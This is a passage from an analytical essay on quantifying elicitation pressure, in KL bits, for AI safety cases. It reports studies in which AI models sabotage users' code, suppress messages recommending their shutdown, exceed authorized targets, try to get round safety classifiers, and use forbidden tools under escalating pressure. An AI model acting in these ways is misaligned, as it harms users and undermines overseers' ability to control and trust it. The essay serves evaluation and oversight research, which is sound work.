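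The χ² in this formula compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, rather than just their actions in a given state. Small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of penalty, and the table shows the median true rewards over five training runs at the best penalty strength.

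| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL over actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL over states and actions visited | −48.9 | −11.73 | Same as over actions |
| Chi-squared over states and actions visited | −47.6 | −11.17 | Same as over actions |
| Base policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |

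Most of the improvement came from comparing visited states, and the choice between chi-squared and KL mattered much less. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions and comparing visited states are equivalent.

The action penalty in these experiments averages the divergence over time steps, which is why many small changes could add up unnoticed. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence summed over a whole run puts an upper limit on how far the distribution of states has moved at any step. Comparing visited states can show that most of that total came from irrelevant wording, but it can also miss a single harmful act. Suppose sabotage takes one step in a 1,000-step run, and its rate rises from one in a million runs to half of all runs. The whole-run KL divergence is then at least 6.2 nats. But the share of all steps that are sabotage rises only from one in a billion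 to one in 2,000, which requires a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats between the distributions of visited states.

Divergence over visited states is also harder to estimate, because no formula gives it directly from token probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator network to distinguish the two policies' states and used its output to estimate the log-ratio. If the base policy reaches a state once in a million runs, a sample of a few thousand base policy runs will probably not include it, so a discriminator trained on that sample can't show whether the state was rare or impossible before the push.

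## Reporting and reviewing the measurement in a safety case

In an invented case, a developer claims that its coding assistant almost never sabotages its users' work. With its normal system prompt and settings, the assistant sabotages 1 in 10,000 answers on a fixed set of tasks. Four teams each raise that rate to one half and measure KL divergence over whole answers on the same tasks.

The sampling team draws 6,931 answers per task and keeps one that shows sabotage, if there is one. The prompting team adds 60 words to each request, using wording it found after 200 rewrites. The fine-tuning team trains on 50 examples and keeps the best of four runs. The steering team tries a vector at 30 layers with 10 coefficients per layer and keeps the best of the 300 combinations.

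| Method | Minimum KL | KL spent | Search cost | Message length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits | 12.8 bits | 0 bits |
| Prompt search | 5.6 bits | 15 bits | 7.6 bits | 180 bits |
| Fine-tuning | 5.6 bits | 40 bits | 2.0 bits | At most 300 bits |
| Steering | 5.6 bits | 11 bits | 8.2 bits | At most 81,920 bits |

The minimum KL is the same in every row because it depends only on the two behaviour rates. The search cost is the base-2 logarithm of the number of attempts. The message length is the number of bits that someone who already has the assistant would need to receive to repeat the push. The sampling team has nothing to send except the judge's instructions, which all four teams share. The prompt takes 180 bits at 3 bits per word, and the steering vector has 5,120 numbers stored at 16 bits each.

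The fine-tuning figure comes from the training losses. Encoding the 50 training answers took 900 bits on the first pass through the data and 600 bits with the trained model, a difference of 300 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that such a difference can be used as an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. The proof assumes a code that gives shorter descriptions to parameters the training algorithm is more likely to produce from those inputs. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues would probably be smaller, since it excludes memorized detail.

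Best-of-n has the lowest KL divergence, followed by steering, the prompt and fine-tuning. The order is reversed when the methods are ranked by the amount of search they require. Steering has by far the longest message, although its KL is the second lowest.

A single total would be worse than any of the columns. Adding KL, search and message gives 18 bits for best-of-n, 203 for the prompt, 342 for fine-tuning and 81,939 for steering. Nearly all of the steering total is the storage size of the vector. Storing its numbers at 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the total by 61,440 bits and might barely change the assistant's answers. Leaving out the message column doesn't help much, because best-of-n and steering then look almost equal at 18 and 19 bits, though steering used twice the KL. The total also counts the sampling team's draws twice, once as search and once as the KL they produced.

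### What a success and a failure each establish

The distance to the behaviour is the smallest KL that would make the assistant sabotage half of its answers. Any successful attempt to elicit the behaviour puts an upper limit on this distance, because another method may need a smaller KL. Here the testers know the reference rate, so they can calculate the distance as 5.6 bits. Often they won't know it and will have only the upper limit.

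Each team could use the minimum-KL formula to find the lowest reference rate compatible with its own result. That rate is 1 in 17 million for the steering team's 11 bits, 1 in 4.3 billion for the prompting team's 15 bits, and 1 in 5 × 10²⁴ for the fine-tuning team's 40 bits. All three bounds hold for an assistant that sabotages 1 in 10,000 answers. A reviewer who reads that sabotage "took 40 bits" and concludes that it requires 40 bits would overestimate the required bits by a factor of seven and underestimate the reference rate by twenty orders of magnitude.

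Suppose the fine-tuning team uses 40 bits and sees no sabotage in 1,000 answers. The team can conclude that this training run, on these examples, left the sabotage rate below about 0.3 per cent, but not that 40 bits are too few to elicit sabotage, because a seventh of that would have been enough in the right direction.

Sampling from the unmodified assistant can establish a minimum distance because it doesn't depend on choosing a direction in which to push the model. If none of 30,000 sampled answers shows the behavior, the upper limit on its reference rate is about 1 in 10,000. Any method would then need at least 5.6 bits of KL divergence to produce the behavior half the time on the same tasks. A developer who wants to claim a minimum distance therefore needs such samples from the deployed system, however many other pushes have failed.

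OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organizations to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims, including that "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion". Apollo will have access to models and training checkpoints, and computing power to run its own tests. If that access includes token probabilities, Apollo could measure how far each elicitation attempt moved a model. Readers who also knew which directions the testers tried could then judge whether the testing was strong.

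### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer should start with the reference policy, because every other figure depends on it. Suppose the invented assistant sabotages 1 in 500 answers when it runs without its system prompt. Testers who used that version as the reference policy would report a minimum KL of 3.5 bits instead of the deployed assistant's 5.6.

The reviewer's next question is which inputs the testers used and how they arrived at them. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at UK AISI built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. The first versions typically produced no cases of such behavior, so the researchers changed the environments until some appeared. These changes are a form of search that a count of the final samples leaves out. If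 the invented teams had discarded 40 versions of a task before settling on one, that would add 5.3 bits of search.

Searching for scenarios that make a model misbehave can also distort the conclusions. In an example from Järviniemi and colleagues, a scenario includes a threat to discontinue the model, and researchers revise the scenario until the model misbehaves. Misbehaviour falls when they remove the threat, but some fall was likely anyway because they had selected the scenario for its high rate of misbehaviour with the threat in place. To reduce this effect, the UK AISI team tried each revision on randomly chosen versions of the scenarios and randomly chosen models. A reviewer can ask for the same, or for final rates from tasks not used in the search.

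The reviewer can then ask which estimator the testers used for the KL divergence, on how many samples, over what length of output and in which unit. The unit alone can change the ranking. If the steering team's figure of 11 were in nats, it would equal 15.9 bits, and steering would have pushed the assistant further than the prompt did.

The judge's false alarms matter more when the reference rate is low. Järviniemi and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with their own and clarified the judges' instructions until misclassifications were rare. That may be good enough for behaviour that occurs in several per cent of runs. But for the invented assistant, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would lower the apparent minimum KL from 5.6 to 3.9 bits, and the steering team's KL efficiency from 51 to 36 per cent.

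Finally, a reviewer should check whether the developer calibrated the methods by measuring exchange rates between them on versions of this model with planted behaviours. If not, the reviewer should compare KL figures only between pushes by the same method, and even then with caution.

### How evaluators state their effort in 2026

Developers combine several kinds of evidence, each naturally counted in its own way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and discusses the limits of each. Only the auditing is elicitation in the full sense, although a fixed evaluation can also put strong pressure on a model if its prompts are unusual.

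The number of sessions in an audit doesn't measure how much pressure each session put on the model. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that Anthropic's main broad audit ran 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with a judge model scoring roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigator model can set the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, prefill the target's answers and rewind the conversation. A session with nothing unusual in it would count the same as one with a prefill that the target would write once in a million answers, which amounts to 20 bits.

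Järviniemi and colleagues report more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, about 2,400 per model in each environment on average. They state their results as odds ratios because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much larger relative change than one from 50 to 54. Odds ratios and KL can rank changes differently. Rises from 1 to 2 per cent and from 33 to 50 per cent both roughly double the odds, but the minimum KL is about 15 times as high for the second. An odds ratio better describes a factor that acts with the same strength on rare and common behaviour, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. They found that strategic factors, such as a threat to the model, explained its behaviour about as well as non-strategic ones, such as instructions on how to reason.

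Other results appear as plain rates. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. A zero is more reassuring when it comes from more trials. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be 3 per cent, and a push of 1.6 bits could raise it to one half. After 10,000 clean trials, raising the rate to one half would take at least 4.85 bits.

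Monitoring of real use can supply the reference rate that elicitation tests need. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. It estimates that these happened less than 0.01 per cent of the time, which is in the same range as the invented assistant's rate. Monitoring gives an upper limit on the true rate only if it catches nearly every case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the company's internal coding traffic. Such simulations are another possible source of reference rates.

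Some findings are reported only in words, without numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, describes the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, they found "modest increases" in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). A KL figure for that intervention would help readers judge whether the increases were modest because the model is robust or because the intervention was weak.

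None of these figures is a KL divergence or a number of bits. Researchers studying reward models still commonly use KL to measure optimization effort, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022 and Aouad and colleagues did in September 2026. Reporting bits would not settle how many are enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't indicate what higher score on its biological tests would have triggered the next threshold. The same complaint would apply to a KL figure, since nobody seems to have proposed a threshold in bits for a safety case.

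### Twelve escalating messages

A tester can also describe pressure by the situation the model faces. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two tools, and told them that either tool would complete it. They explicitly forbade one tool and explained the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so a model could finish the task only by breaking the rule.

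The model then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, all of one kind. There were six kinds, including shortage of time, financial loss and threats to the agent itself. In the messages about time, for example, the deadline could shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The messages also came from increasingly senior sources, from automated notifications up to executives and board members. The model had up to 12 turns at each level, including level 0 with no pressure, for a maximum of 156. The run ended early if the model used the forbidden tool. Resilience is the average level at which the model used that tool, counting only the runs in which it did.

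The table shows the results for six of the twelve models, with the minimum KL calculated from the two rates. Because the rates are averages over many scenarios, the true minimum could be higher.

| Model | Rate without pressure | Rate by the end of level 12 | Minimum KL | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 0.12 bits | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 0.10 bits | 1.8 |
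| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 1.08 bits | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.95 bits | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 0.53 bits | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 0.10 bits | 1.1 |

The levels describe the kind of pressure put on the model, which a figure of 1.08 bits does not. A company that plans to let an agent work to tight deadlines can look up how models behaved under that kind of pressure and judge whether its own staff would ever send such messages. The minimum KL is also the same for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 8B, although Qwen used the forbidden tool in most scenarios before any pressure began. An outside tester can run the benchmark through an ordinary interface, without token probabilities.

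However, the level numbers only show order. The step from level 3 to level 4 may not be equal to the step from 8 to 9, so averaging the levels into a resilience score is questionable. The score also excludes runs in which the model never broke the rule. GPT-4o has the highest score in the table, even though it used the forbidden tool almost four times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

The final rates are cumulative, so it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed. If GPT-4o had thirteen independent chances to break the rule, at 4.7 per cent each, it would break it in 46.5 per cent of scenarios, close to the observed 46.1 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, since repeated attempts at one scenario are unlikely to be independent. Sehwag and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message. But any new message prompts the model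 to try again, and a comparison with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of the rise came from the pressure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39 per cent, half of the observed rate, so extra chances alone explain its result much less well.

Bits are more useful for comparing changes of different kinds. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the whole sequence of messages raised the rate from 7.8 to 15.8 per cent, which takes at least 0.05 bits. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, while keeping the same warning about its effects, raised the rate at the end of the sequence from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, which takes at least 0.70 bits. The twelve levels don't include a change of name, so Sehwag and colleagues report its effect separately, in percentage points.

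A tester with access to token probabilities could report both scales. After each level, the tester would rescore the model's actions with the pressure messages removed from its context and average the log-ratios over many runs. The report would then give a KL figure for each level, alongside a description of the deadline and who set it.
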